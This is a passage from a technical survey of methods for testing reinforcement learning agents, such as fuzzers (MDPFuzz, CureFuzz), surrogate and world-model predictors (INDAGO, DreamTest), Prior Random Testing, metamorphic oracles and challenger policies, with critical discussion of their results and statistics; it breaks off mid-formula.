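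In the second stage, Mazouni and Gotlieb gave each method 5,000 tests instead of an equal amount of time. They added three environments (Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a taxi on a grid) and a comparison with random testing, and repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing in six of the seven environments, which confirms that this kind of fuzzing works. But the density guidance didn't help in any environment, as the reward-only version always found at least as many failures as the full one, with 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. The density calculation also more than doubled the running time everywhere except in CARLA, where the simulation takes most of the time.

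The two stages gave conflicting results on CARLA. The reward-only version lost under a time limit, which should have favoured it because it is faster, so speed can't explain the conflict. The cause could be the altered formula in the original code, or it could be chance, since there were only three repetitions.

Mazouni and Gotlieb also checked whether poor settings were to blame. They tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the two other parameters, but none justified the density guidance. Most of the densities were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. A product of many fractions can easily become that small or large. In a run of 100 states, 99 fractions of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and 99 fractions of 1.1 multiply to about 12,500. This is a weakness of one measure of novelty, and Mazouni and Gotlieb say that more research is needed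 before extending their conclusion to other kinds of coverage guidance.

Lunar Lander was the environment where fuzzing didn't beat random testing. A test there is only two numbers, which set the initial push on the spacecraft, and the agent fails about 0.5% of the time. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the agent from 4 million evenly spaced starting points and found the failures bunched together, notably in one corner, so a fuzzer should have had an advantage. They call its lack of one a limitation of search by mutation but don't explain further.

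A high count can also include little variety, because a fuzzer that has found one failure can easily produce many more that are nearly the same. In CARLA and Coop Navi, the fuzzers' failures were concentrated in a few clusters, while those from random testing were spread widely.

### CureFuzz: novelty from prediction error

CureFuzz addresses this with a different measure of novelty, called curiosity. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, adapted it from a technique that encourages reinforcement learning agents to explore. It uses two small neural networks of the same shape. The first, $T$, has random weights that never change, so its output for any state is arbitrary but fixed. The second, $P$, learns to reproduce this output for the states that come up during fuzzing. The error for a state $s$ is

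$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2$$

This error is small for states like those $P$ has often trained on and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. A run's curiosity score is the average error over its states.

MDPFuzz uses novelty only to decide which configurations to keep. CureFuzz also uses it to choose seeds, giving each seed the weight

$$e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma r'$$

where $r$ is the total reward, $i$ is the curiosity score and $r'$ is how far the final state moves after a small change to the start. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three. A seed is therefore more likely to come up if the agent did badly, saw something new or reacted strongly to a small change.

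He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which trains a generative model to propose scenarios and measures novelty from the final state alone. They ran each method five times on each system, for 12 hours each time. The table gives the average number of crashes.

| System | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
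| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes in every environment except Coop Navi. There, G-Model mostly found collisions between agents that started near the edge of the allowed area, while the starting positions from CureFuzz were more spread out.

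The last column shows that curiosity contributes a great deal to CureFuzz, but not that CureFuzz would beat a good fuzzer that uses reward alone. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz without curiosity found only a quarter as many crashes as MDPFuzz, while the reward-only fuzzer in the replication found far more than MDPFuzz. He and colleagues didn't include that fuzzer in their comparison. They also used the released MDPFuzz code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the bugs, so the MDPFuzz figures for Coop Navi and BipedalWalker may be unreliable.

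To measure how varied the crashes were, He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into equal intervals and counted the cells that contained a crash. For the reinforcement learning agent in CARLA, the result depends heavily on the size of the cells. With 100 intervals per dimension, the crashes from CureFuzz fell in 89 cells and those from MDPFuzz in 30. With 5 intervals, the figures were 10 and 9. So CureFuzz found many more crashes that differ in detail, but they covered hardly any more of the broad regions of the state space.

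Curiosity is also quick to calculate. CureFuzz took about 0.01 seconds or less per test for choosing and scoring, while MDPFuzz took up to a second.

### Stopping early and keeping varied tests

Another way to avoid repetition is to stop a run early if it is too similar to others, as SeqDivFuzz (Wang and colleagues, 2023) does. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe it as a faster form of MDPFuzz with a second model, trained before fuzzing begins, that estimates how different a run is from others. The fuzzer checks this estimate at fixed points and ends the run if the sequence of states is not varied enough.

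Ending a 300-step run after 60 steps saves 80% of the simulation time. But some failures may follow an ordinary beginning. If the fuzzer stops a run after a car has driven down a familiar road for 60 steps, it misses the crash into a parked van that would have happened at step 200. Early stopping therefore helps only if the first part of a run predicts the rest well enough.

Quality-diversity search limits repetition by keeping only one test in the pool for each kind of behaviour. The tester chooses a few features of behaviour, such as a car's average speed and its average distance from the middle of the lane, and divides their possible values into a grid. Of the tests that fall into a cell, the search keeps only the one on which the agent has done worst so far. A hundred variants of the same crash then take up just one cell.

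Choosing the features is difficult. If they are poorly chosen, two very different crashes can land in the same cell and one is lost. He et al. left DeepHyperion, a tool of this kind, out of their comparison because they lacked suitable features for their environments and the expertise to design them. In the broader comparison by Kang et al., no fuzzer ranked first in both variety of starting configurations and variety of behaviour.

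### STARLA: a genetic search over episodes

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm whose candidates are whole episodes, each a sequence of states and actions.

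STARLA looks for episodes that contain an unsafe state, which Zolfagharian and colleagues call functional faults. They separate these from reward faults, where the agent earns less than some threshold. An unsafe episode can earn a higher reward than a safe one, since a car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner. A search that looks only for low reward can therefore miss functional faults. MDPFuzz would find such a car's failures by chance or because it favors unfamiliar states, but its preference for low reward would lead the search away from them.

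STARLA uses a machine-learning model to predict which episodes contain a fault. In his thesis, Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, names this model as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Raw states are too numerous for it to learn from, so STARLA first groups together states that look alike to the agent. It divides each Q-value by a constant $d$ and rounds the result up to a whole number:

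$$g(s, a) = \lceil Q(s, a) / d \rceil$$

Two states belong to the same group if they have the same $g$ for every action, so a larger $d$ gives larger groups. Suppose $d = 1$ and there are two actions. A state with Q-values of 4.2 and 7.9 and a second state with 4.8 and 7.3 both round up to 5 and 8, so they form one group. A third state with 5.1 and 7.3 falls into a different group, although it is closer to the second state than the first state is. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they make the grouping consistent and fast.

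Combining parts of two episodes can produce a sequence that the agent would never play. Zolfagharian and colleagues therefore distinguish a valid episode, in which each state can follow from the one before, from a consistent episode, which the agent's policy would also produce. Only a consistent episode shows a failure of this agent, so STARLA has to run the agent again to confirm its results.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on deep Q-learning agents for two small tasks, Cart Pole and Mountain Car. It found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. The method assumes that the agent has a fixed list of actions and always takes the same action in the same state, so it suits the Mario agents but not, for example, an agent that can steer at any angle.

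The methods so far need different kinds of access. In every case, the tester must also be able to tell whether the agent failed.

| Method | What the tester observes in each run | What the tester needs from the agent or its training |
|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | States and total reward | Nothing |
| MDPFuzz without density | Total reward | Nothing |
| CureFuzz | States and total reward | Nothing |
| SeqDivFuzz | States during the run, and total reward | Nothing |
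| Quality-diversity search | The chosen features and a score | Nothing |
| STARLA | States and actions | Q-values and training data |

A company that buys an agent from a supplier can usually observe states but may not have access to the Q-values. Without them, it couldn't use STARLA, which also doesn't apply to agents that learn no Q-values.

### Predicting failure without running the simulator

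A fuzzer has to run the agent on every candidate configuration, and one run in a detailed simulator can take tens of seconds. A surrogate model predicts whether the agent will fail on a configuration, so the tester can skip most of these runs and simulate only the configurations that look most likely to cause a failure.

The agent's training log already contains the data needed to train such a model. Biagiola and Tonella used this data in a 2024 method called INDAGO, which Xu and colleagues describe in their paper on DreamTest. INDAGO trains a small neural network on starting configurations and their recorded outcomes, pass or fail. It then searches for configurations for which the network predicts a high probability of failure. The search can use a genetic algorithm or hill climbing, which repeatedly changes a configuration in the direction that raises the predicted probability. Both start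 from failures in the training log.

This approach needs no access to the agent's network and no record of its states or actions. But the network that predicts failures has to learn to link, for example, the layout of a car park to a collision 50 steps later, with no data on the steps in between.

### DreamTest: predicting the whole episode

DreamTest fills in those steps. Xu and colleagues train a world model, a neural network that predicts how the environment will change after an action. It learns from the training log, which includes every observation, action and reward.

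The world model needs only a starting configuration to produce an imagined episode. It turns the configuration into an internal state and predicts the agent's first action. It then calculates the next internal state from that state and action, and repeats the process. The internal state has a deterministic part that carries information forward and a random part, so the same configuration can lead to different episodes. The model also receives the configuration again at each step, so that the shape of the road, for example, is still available when the imagined car comes to a bend.

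At every step $t$, the model predicts the probability $d_t$ that the episode ends there and a failure score $y_t$ between 0 and 1. The score for the episode is

$$\sum_t \left( \prod_{j<t} (1 - d_j) \right) d_t \, y_t$$

The product is the probability that the episode has lasted until step $t$. Suppose an episode has three steps with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and failure scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The chances of ending at each step are then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Weighting the failure scores by these chances gives a total of 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.47. DreamTest averages this total over several imagined episodes. The average is useful for ranking configurations but isn't a true probability, partly because Xu and colleagues gave failed episodes extra weight in training.

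The imagined episodes are only roughly accurate. The model reproduced the agent's actions fairly well in Parking and Humanoid ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect) and less well in DonkeyCar (0.64). After 30 steps, its average error in the state was 0.62 in Parking, compared with 0.91 for guessing the average training episode. It was barely better than that guess in Humanoid (0.48 against 0.53) and DonkeyCar (0.55 against 0.60). Some of the logged actions come from earlier versions of the agent, so the model doesn't copy only the final policy. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy instead in future work.

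Even so, the imagined steps contain useful information. Xu and colleagues tested this by keeping the trained world model but predicting failure directly from its representation of the configuration. The quality of the ranking, measured as explained below, fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar and from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking. In Humanoid it fell only from 0.210 to 0.205. A Humanoid configuration describes the body's starting position, which may largely determine whether it falls, whereas a driving failure depends on what happens along the way.

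### Checking old failures and counting only new ones

Earlier evaluations of surrogates treated the outcomes in the training log as correct, although 2% to 10% of them no longer hold for the final agent. Xu and colleagues therefore scored every surrogate twice, once against the logged outcomes and once against new outcomes from the final agent.

Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of predicted failures that are real, and recall is the share of real failures that the surrogate finds. The AUPRC combines the two over all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate.

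| Task | Failure rate, final agent | DreamTest, old outcomes | DreamTest, new outcomes | Best other surrogate, new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.393 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

The correction changed the scores, but DreamTest still came first on all three tasks. Its lead in Humanoid was not statistically significant. Its score of 0.120 in Parking is more than eight times what random ranking would achieve but is still low, and the agent passes many of the configurations that DreamTest ranks highly.

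DreamTest also had the highest AUPRC on five sets of configurations unlike those in training. Its lead was largest in Parking when cars started from more extreme positions (0.203 against 0.083). For parking slots absent from training, the lead was small and not significant (0.067 against 0.058).

The second correction excludes failures that were already known. A search that starts from recorded failures can return the same ones, and earlier studies counted these as successful finds. Xu and colleagues counted a failure only if its configuration differed from that of every failure in the log when compared at four decimal places.

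Counting only new failures, instead of all failures as before, makes the genetic algorithm look much worse in DonkeyCar. Combined with DreamTest, it produced an average of 36.8 failures from 50 simulated tests, but 33.0 of them were exact copies from the log and only 3.8 were new. Ranking a fresh pool of 3,000 random configurations and simulating the top 50 gave 12.2 new failures.

Xu and colleagues gave every method 50 simulated tests and repeated each experiment ten times. With ten world models averaged together, DreamTest's best results were 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 in Humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best results for other surrogates, also averaged over ten models, were 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The differences were significant in Parking and DonkeyCar but not in Humanoid. These figures use whichever search worked best for each surrogate on each task, which for DreamTest was hill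 climbing in Parking and ranking in the other two. A tester with a new agent wouldn't know in advance which search to use, and the wrong choice can reduce the number of failures found by more than DreamTest's advantage over other surrogates. With the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar, two of the simpler surrogates found more new failures than DreamTest.

MDPFuzz, with or without its density guidance, found fewer than one new failure on average in Parking and DonkeyCar. But 50 tests is very few for a fuzzer, which has to learn about the agent from the tests themselves, and the replication used 5,000. The comparison shows the value of the training log when only a few simulations can be run, but it gives little evidence about which method is better when many can be run.

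A failure counts as new by this definition even if it differs from an old one only in the third decimal place. Xu and colleagues therefore grouped the new failures by how the agent behaved, for example by the path of the car. They repeated the grouping with every number of groups from 2 to 40, so that the result wouldn't depend on one choice. With ranking, DreamTest's failures covered the most groups in Parking and Humanoid for almost every number of groups. In DonkeyCar, several simpler surrogates covered more groups when there were few, and DreamTest covered the most when there were many.

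Training one world model took about 20 minutes for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, and the best results needed ten of them. The network that INDAGO uses took less than 10 minutes to train. Scoring 3,000 configurations then takes about 30 seconds. Hill climbing in DonkeyCar still took 30 to 40 hours, because most small changes to a road produced one that the simulator didn't allow. Ranking took about half an hour.

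## Using task difficulty to choose and judge tests

Most fuzzers treat low reward as a sign that a failure is near. A well-trained agent earns a high reward almost everywhere, so reward gives these fuzzers little guidance. But a person who understands the task can often tell which configurations are hard without running the agent. For example, a pole that starts tilted and falling is harder to balance than one that starts upright and at rest. Lin and colleagues use this kind of knowledge to decide what to test first. It can also help a tester decide whether the agent was at fault for a failure.

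### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' Prior Random Testing begins with the hardest configurations, then spreads further tests as evenly as possible over the rest. The tester first specifies the hardest value for each number in a configuration. In Cart Pole, these are the extremes of all four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's tilt and rotation), because the agent has to keep them all close to zero. In Lunar Lander, the hardest tests start with the strongest push. In Humanoid, they start furthest from the normal standing pose, which takes 47 numbers to describe. In Mountain Car, the hardest start should instead be in the middle of the range, where the car stands still at the bottom of the valley.

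The method doesn't use the results of earlier tests, so the tester could choose all the tests before running the agent. Each new test should be as far as possible from all existing ones, so that the tests are spread evenly. Finding such a test is very hard when each test is described by many numbers, but easy when it is described by one.

Suppose a configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, and there are already tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method next tests the point farthest from its nearest existing test. That point is 1, which is 0.3 away from the test at 0.7. The test after that is 0.5, the midpoint of the gap between 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.2 away from both. The method reaches the edges early because a gap at the edge counts at its full width, while a gap between two tests counts at half its width. This suits tasks that are hardest at the extremes.

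When there are several numbers to set, the method sets them one at a time. In a step called dimension reduction, it finds the widest gap for each number, divides it by that number's full range, and fills the gap with the largest result. The next step, local recombination, keeps only the existing tests close to the new value. The method then looks for gaps in the remaining numbers among those tests alone.

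For example, suppose there are 100 tests of a cart's position and speed, and the widest gap is at the left edge of the position range. The new test gets that position. The method then keeps the 10 tests whose positions are closest to it and looks for the widest gap in *their* speeds, because the speeds of carts that started elsewhere don't matter here. With $n$ existing tests and $M$ numbers, it keeps a share of about

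$$\tau = n^{-1/M}$$

in each round, so that roughly one test is left after all $M$ rounds. For 100 tests and two numbers, this share is a tenth. For 100 tests and the 47 numbers in Humanoid it is 91%, so each round narrows the choice only slightly.

The method adds randomness to each value, and a setting called the confidence, $\lambda$, controls how much. At $\lambda = 1$, the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. Lin and colleagues used $\lambda = 20$, which usually puts the value very close to the calculated point.

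For Mountain Car, the method needs to start from the middle instead of the edges. Lin and colleagues do this by generating the tests as usual and then moving them with a mapping. For a range from 0 to 1, the mapping is

$$\mathcal{F}(t) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - t & \text{if } t \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - t & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Tests at 0 and 1 both move to 0.5, and a test at 0.1 moves to 0.4. The mapping flips each half of the range, so evenly spaced tests stay evenly spaced.

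### How many tests it took to find a failure

Lin and colleagues tried the method on the four well-trained agents described earlier, which failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. They counted how many tests each method needed to find one failure and averaged the count over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 62.65 | 70.15 | 444.3 | 524.9 |
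| Random testing | 491.5 | 532.8 | 2,177.1 | 1,261.3 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341.4 | 616.1 | 96.0 | 1,268.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,182.6 | 613.5 | 1,502.4 | 1,116.6 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,616.5 | 566.9 | 656.1 | 1,789.3 |
| G-Model | 657.5 | 836.3 | over 96,000 | 4,008.2 |

Prior Random Testing needed the fewest tests on three of the four tasks. It used 87% fewer tests than random testing in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 80% fewer in Mountain Car and 58% fewer in Humanoid. The Humanoid figure is probably too high. Random testing needed 1,261 tests there, which seems to be bad luck, because an agent that fails 112 times in 100,000 should fail a random test once in 893 on average. Against 893, the reduction is 41%. Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search in Humanoid could also be due to chance, but its results there were steadier. Its slowest search took 1,461 tests,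 compared with 3,069 for random testing and 7,992 for quality-diversity search.

The fuzzers did badly in Cart Pole because all passes earn the same reward there. In Lunar Lander, reward misled them because some safe starts in the middle of the range also earned little. Reward was a good guide in Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point for every step and fails after 200 steps. Starts near the failures pass slowly and earn low rewards, so following low reward leads the search towards the failures. Prior Random Testing was also aimed at slightly the wrong place, since the failures clustered around position −0.3, while Lin and colleagues had named −0.5 as the hardest.

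MDPFuzz's result of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 passing tests that Lin and colleagues gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each before they began to count. A tester without such a collection would have to run those tests first, and at this agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would have about a two-in-three chance of finding a failure. So MDPFuzz makes good use of earlier runs in Mountain Car, but it wouldn't necessarily be the quickest way to find a first failure without them.

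The comparison also counts only the first failure, and fuzzers are often most effective after that. These results therefore don't contradict the replication in which fuzzers found more failures than random testing in most environments.

### Failures in blocks and failures at isolated points

Lin and colleagues trained three agents for each task except Humanoid, using eight learning algorithms in total, and mapped their failures with up to 100,000 tests. Many failures formed solid blocks in the part of the range where the task gave reason to expect them. Agents trained by different algorithms on the same task had blocks in similar places. This supports the idea that some weaknesses come from the task and that a tester can guess them before seeing the agent. Other failures were isolated points in places where nothing about the task suggested a problem.

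Evenly spaced tests work well when failures form blocks. If a configuration is a single number, 100 evenly spaced tests will hit any block that covers more than about 1% of the range, while 100 random tests would miss a block of that size 37% of the time. But if a failure is a tiny isolated point, even spacing is hardly better than random choice.

Lin and colleagues could not map the failures in Humanoid, because trying just two values for each of its 47 numbers would take about 140 trillion tests. (They give $2^{47}$ as $10^{11}$, which is more than a thousand times too low.) So it is unclear whether the Humanoid agent's failures form blocks. If they don't, that could explain why the method saved least there.

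Searching one promising area intensively can miss failures elsewhere. In Cart Pole, quality-diversity search found many failures but missed those where the cart starts at the far left with no speed, and Lin and colleagues report that running more tests hardly helped.

### When an agent passes the harder test and fails the easier one

Prior Random Testing goes on to easier tests because passing the hardest ones doesn't guarantee passing the rest. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, found agents that passed a difficult test but failed an easier version of it. In one of their games, Highway, the agent has to steer through traffic on a two-lane road. Suppose the agent gets through, but crashes when the tester removes one of the cars ahead. The crash was avoidable, because the agent could have survived by repeating its earlier moves.

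Eniser and colleagues turn this into an oracle. They say that a state $t$ *relaxes* a state $s$ if, for every policy that starts from $s$, there is a policy that starts from $t$ and succeeds whenever the first one does. Let $P(\pi, s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and let $P^*(s)$ be the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve there. If the agent fails more often from the easier state, then

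$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can do better than the best one, and the third because $t$ is easier than $s$. Together they show that the agent fails from $t$ more often than necessary. The tester only needs to know which state is easier, not how to solve either one.

This argument holds only if the easier state really is easier. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one does no harm. In a simulator where drivers react to each other, removing a car might let the one stuck behind it speed up and create a new danger. Eniser and colleagues lowered the ground in Lunar Lander to give the agent more time to land, and smoothed the ground in BipedalWalker. Both changes look safe, but this is a judgement that hasn't been proved.

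Chance is another complication. The quickest version of the oracle fixes the simulator's random events and runs the agent once from each state. If the agent fails only from the easier state, some other policy would have survived those events, but the agent's choice could still have been the right one. For example, a driver who changes lanes to avoid a likely collision may still have an unlikely one in the new lane. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared failure frequencies over 50 runs, which confirmed 98% of the Lunar Lander failures flagged by the quick version.

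Another weakness is that the second check can flag an agent by chance. It compares a state with up to 500 harder ones and flags the agent if the agent seems to fail less often from any of them. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time from a state and from all 500 harder ones, and no policy could do better. It would fail about 5 of 50 runs from each state, but by luck it would fail fewer from some of the harder ones, so the oracle would almost certainly flag it. Eniser and colleagues leave proper confidence limits to future work.

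In the follow-up *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare rewards instead of failures and use a stricter rule. They run the agent $N$ times from each state and flag the easier state only if the agent earns less from it every time. If the agent does equally well from both states and ties are rare, the probability of this is $1/2^N$, or about 0.1% for ten runs.

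The oracle also works best when the two states differ only slightly. If $t$ is much easier than $s$, the agent will probably pass both or, if it fails $t$, fail $s$ too. The tester can't tell from either result whether the failure was avoidable. When Eniser and colleagues find no revealing pair for a failure, they can't conclude that the agent could not have avoided it.

Highway was simple enough to check every case exactly. With random events fixed, the exact check found an average of 79.8 avoidable failures per run, and the oracle found 71.2 of them. In Lunar Lander, a search for solutions to the tests the agent had failed showed that at least half of those failures were unavoidable. A tester who counted every crash as the agent's fault would have blamed it for at least twice as many failures as it could have avoided. The fuzzer had created the tests by taking a random number of steps from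 an earlier state, and some of these walks left the spacecraft where it could not avoid crashing.

It is less clear why an agent would fail an easier test. One likely reason is that making a task easier can also produce inputs unlike those the network saw in training. A gap in the traffic, for example, makes driving simpler but may create an unfamiliar image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests for this by running trained Atari agents, without further training, on versions of their games with less visual or strategic complexity, and on versions with changes that shouldn't matter, such as different colours. An agent that has learned the task should score at least as well on these versions, but one that relies on superficial cues may not.

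In all of this work, a person has to design the easier versions unless a complete model of the task exists. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues generate them automatically for classical planning problems. They look for pairs of states in which every move available in the harder state has a counterpart in the easier one. Deciding exactly whether a state exposes a flaw in the policy is as hard as solving the planning problem, so their oracles, like the manual ones, recognise only some flaws.

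### Other ways to show that a failure was avoidable

A known solution is more direct evidence than a comparison of two tests. In Mario, the reference trace provides a solution for the simple and interval tests, and AIProbe uses a planner to look for one. Both need a search that can solve the task, which takes more computation as the task gets harder. The oracle of Eniser and colleagues avoids this search by using the agent's own success on a harder test as evidence.

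A second policy can also show that a failure was avoidable by passing the test that the first one failed. Betten and colleagues use this check to decide which tests to keep. Lin and colleagues published a separate agent for each of Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car to show that the failures they found there could be avoided.

For Humanoid, they make a weaker, more indirect argument that the easier tests can be solved because the hardest ones can. By their definition, the hardest Humanoid tests set each of the 47 numbers to one extreme or the other, and there are $2^{47}$ such tests, far too many to check. The argument also assumes that the tester has identified the hardest tests correctly, and in Mountain Car the tester's guess was slightly off.

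A second policy that fails as well proves nothing, because agents that learned in the same way may share a weakness.

### A comparison policy trained on the test results

Training a second agent from scratch can take as long as training the first. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) save most of that time by training the second agent on data from the tests. Their method, Delta, starts with a two-hour session of CureFuzz, which several of them had also worked on. Delta records every state, action and reward from the session and uses them to train a second policy, called the challenger. This is offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of data without acting in the environment.

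A challenger policy trained on another agent's behaviour can do better than that agent by combining parts of different runs. Suppose one run started well but finished badly, and another started badly but reached the same point and recovered from there. The challenger can learn the good start from the first run and the good finish from the second. Of the three training algorithms tried, the most useful was BCQ, which lets the challenger choose only actions similar to those in the data, because its estimates for other actions would be unreliable.

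Delta then runs the agent and the challenger from the same starting states, chosen by another fuzzer. It reports an issue whenever

$$R(\tau_{\text{ca}}) > R(\tau_{\text{aut}}) + \delta$$

where $R(\tau_{\text{ca}})$ is the challenger's total reward, $R(\tau_{\text{aut}})$ is the agent's, and $\delta$ is a margin that He and colleagues set to 0. An issue therefore means that the agent could have earned more, not that it did anything unsafe. In Mountain Car, reaching the top one step later than the challenger is enough. In Cart Pole the two meanings are closer, because an agent can only earn less than the challenger if its pole falls or its cart leaves the track.

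The next table shows averages over five two-hour sessions. The grid column shows how many cells contain at least one issue when the range of starting states is divided into a grid. For the last column, He and colleagues grouped the agent's runs by similarity, using three different cut-offs.

| Task | Issues | Grid cells with an issue | Kinds of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 105.6 | 81.0 | 4 to 100 |
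| Mountain Car | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | 3 to 4 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | 55 to 279 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 57 to 1,030 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 445 to 1,506 |

The 3,752 issues in Mountain Car come from only three or four kinds of behaviour, so the number of issues is a poor measure of how many things are wrong with the agent.

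A challenger can also reveal many issues without being the better policy, because even two equally good policies will each do better from some starting states. In Acrobot, where Delta reported the most issues, the challengers did slightly worse than the agent on average (−84.2 against −81.3). If the environment and the agent are deterministic, each issue still shows that a higher reward was possible from that state.

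If the environment is random, the results of one run of each policy could differ by luck. In a version of Hopper with random wind, He and colleagues therefore ran both policies five times from each state and reported an issue only if the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Delta found 87.8 issues there. But a fuzzer tries many states, and a 5% level allows up to about 50 false alarms per 1,000 starting states where the two policies are equally good, so some of the 87.8 may be due to chance.

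When the challenger doesn't win, the agent still may not be close to the best possible. The challenger learned from the agent's own runs, and BCQ keeps its actions close to those in the runs. If the agent never tried braking in some situation, the challenger probably won't either, and both will crash. He and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that this result is useful because it confirms that the agent is already close to the best possible. They themselves describe the number of issues as a lower bound, since the challenger may be poorly trained in situations the first round of testing didn't cover.

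### What it means when every test passes

A random sample of tests can support a claim about how often an agent fails, even if it never fails in the sample. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ passes is the one that would produce them only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

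If an agent passes all of n random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or about 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. The Mountain Car agent fails 0.056% of random tests. To show with 95% confidence that another agent fails less often than that, a tester would need to see it pass about 5,350 random tests in a row.

The bound holds only if the tester draws the tests independently from a fixed distribution. It therefore doesn't apply to fuzzers, which choose each test based on earlier results, to Prior Random Testing, which places each test away from the others, or to tests at boundary states. Such tests are good at finding failures, but a tester who wants to state a failure rate needs a separate random sample.

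Even then, the failure rate applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. Suppose a Mountain Car agent passes 1,000 tests with starting positions spread evenly from −1 to 0, but in actual use the car always starts between −0.35 and −0.25, with everything else unchanged. Each position in that tenth of the range is then ten times as likely as it was in the tests, so the failure rate in use could be ten times as high, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. If the car can also start outside the tested range, the tests give no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

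Lin and colleagues used the same random seed for the simulator in all their tests, which makes failures easy to reproduce, but a failure rate measured with one seed may not hold for others. The bound applies only to one fixed policy. If the tester retrains the agent, even to remove a single failure, earlier passes no longer count towards $n$, and sampling has to start again.

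## Training from demonstrations found by search

The depth-first search that finds dangerous situations also produces a reference trace, a complete recording of how to finish the level. In the 2024 study, Tappler and colleagues used this trace to train agents as well as test them. They generated thousands of variations on it, kept the ones that finished the level, and trained agents on them both before and during the agents' own attempts.

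An agent would learn little from a single recording, because the recording shows only one action in each state along one path. If the agent jumps a moment too late, it enters a state the recording doesn't cover.

### From one trace to many

The variations come from the genetic algorithm of the 2022 study. Each candidate is a list of actions, and the first generation contains only the reference trace. The algorithm makes each new candidate by combining two candidates from the previous generation or mutating one, favouring those with high fitness.

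Crossover combines two parents by joining the first parent's actions before a random position to the second parent's actions after it. To mutate a parent, the algorithm draws a number $x$ from 1 to 15, then inserts, removes or replaces $x$ actions at a random place, or appends $x$ actions at the end. After each change it stops with probability 0.2, so a mutation averages five changes. In 2022, Tappler and colleagues used crossover for only a quarter of new candidates because they wanted varied traces.

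Many candidates are likely to fail because the actions don't adapt to what happens in the game. If a mutation inserts three steps of running before a pit, the jump that used to clear the pit comes three steps late, and Mario falls in. A change near the end of a trace is more likely to work than one near the start, because it leaves most of the trace intact.

The algorithm runs each candidate in the game and calculates its fitness. In the 2022 study this was

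$$F(\tau) = \lambda_{cov}\, fc(\tau) + \lambda_{pos}\, r_{pos}(\tau) + \lambda_{neg}\,\big(1 - |r_{neg}(\tau)|\big)$$

where $r_{pos}$ is the positive reward, mostly for progress through the level, and $r_{neg}$ is the negative reward, mostly for time spent. Both are relative to the largest value in the current generation. The term $fc$ measures how many new states the trace visits. The weights were 2 for new states, 1.5 for positive reward and 1 for negative reward, so exploration counted most.

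The formula for $fc$ in the 2022 paper contains a mistake. The text describes it as the number of newly visited states, divided by the largest such number in the generation, which is

$$fc(\tau) = \frac{|Cov(\tau) \setminus Cov_{prev}|}{\max_{\tau'} |Cov(\tau') \setminus Cov_{prev}|}$$

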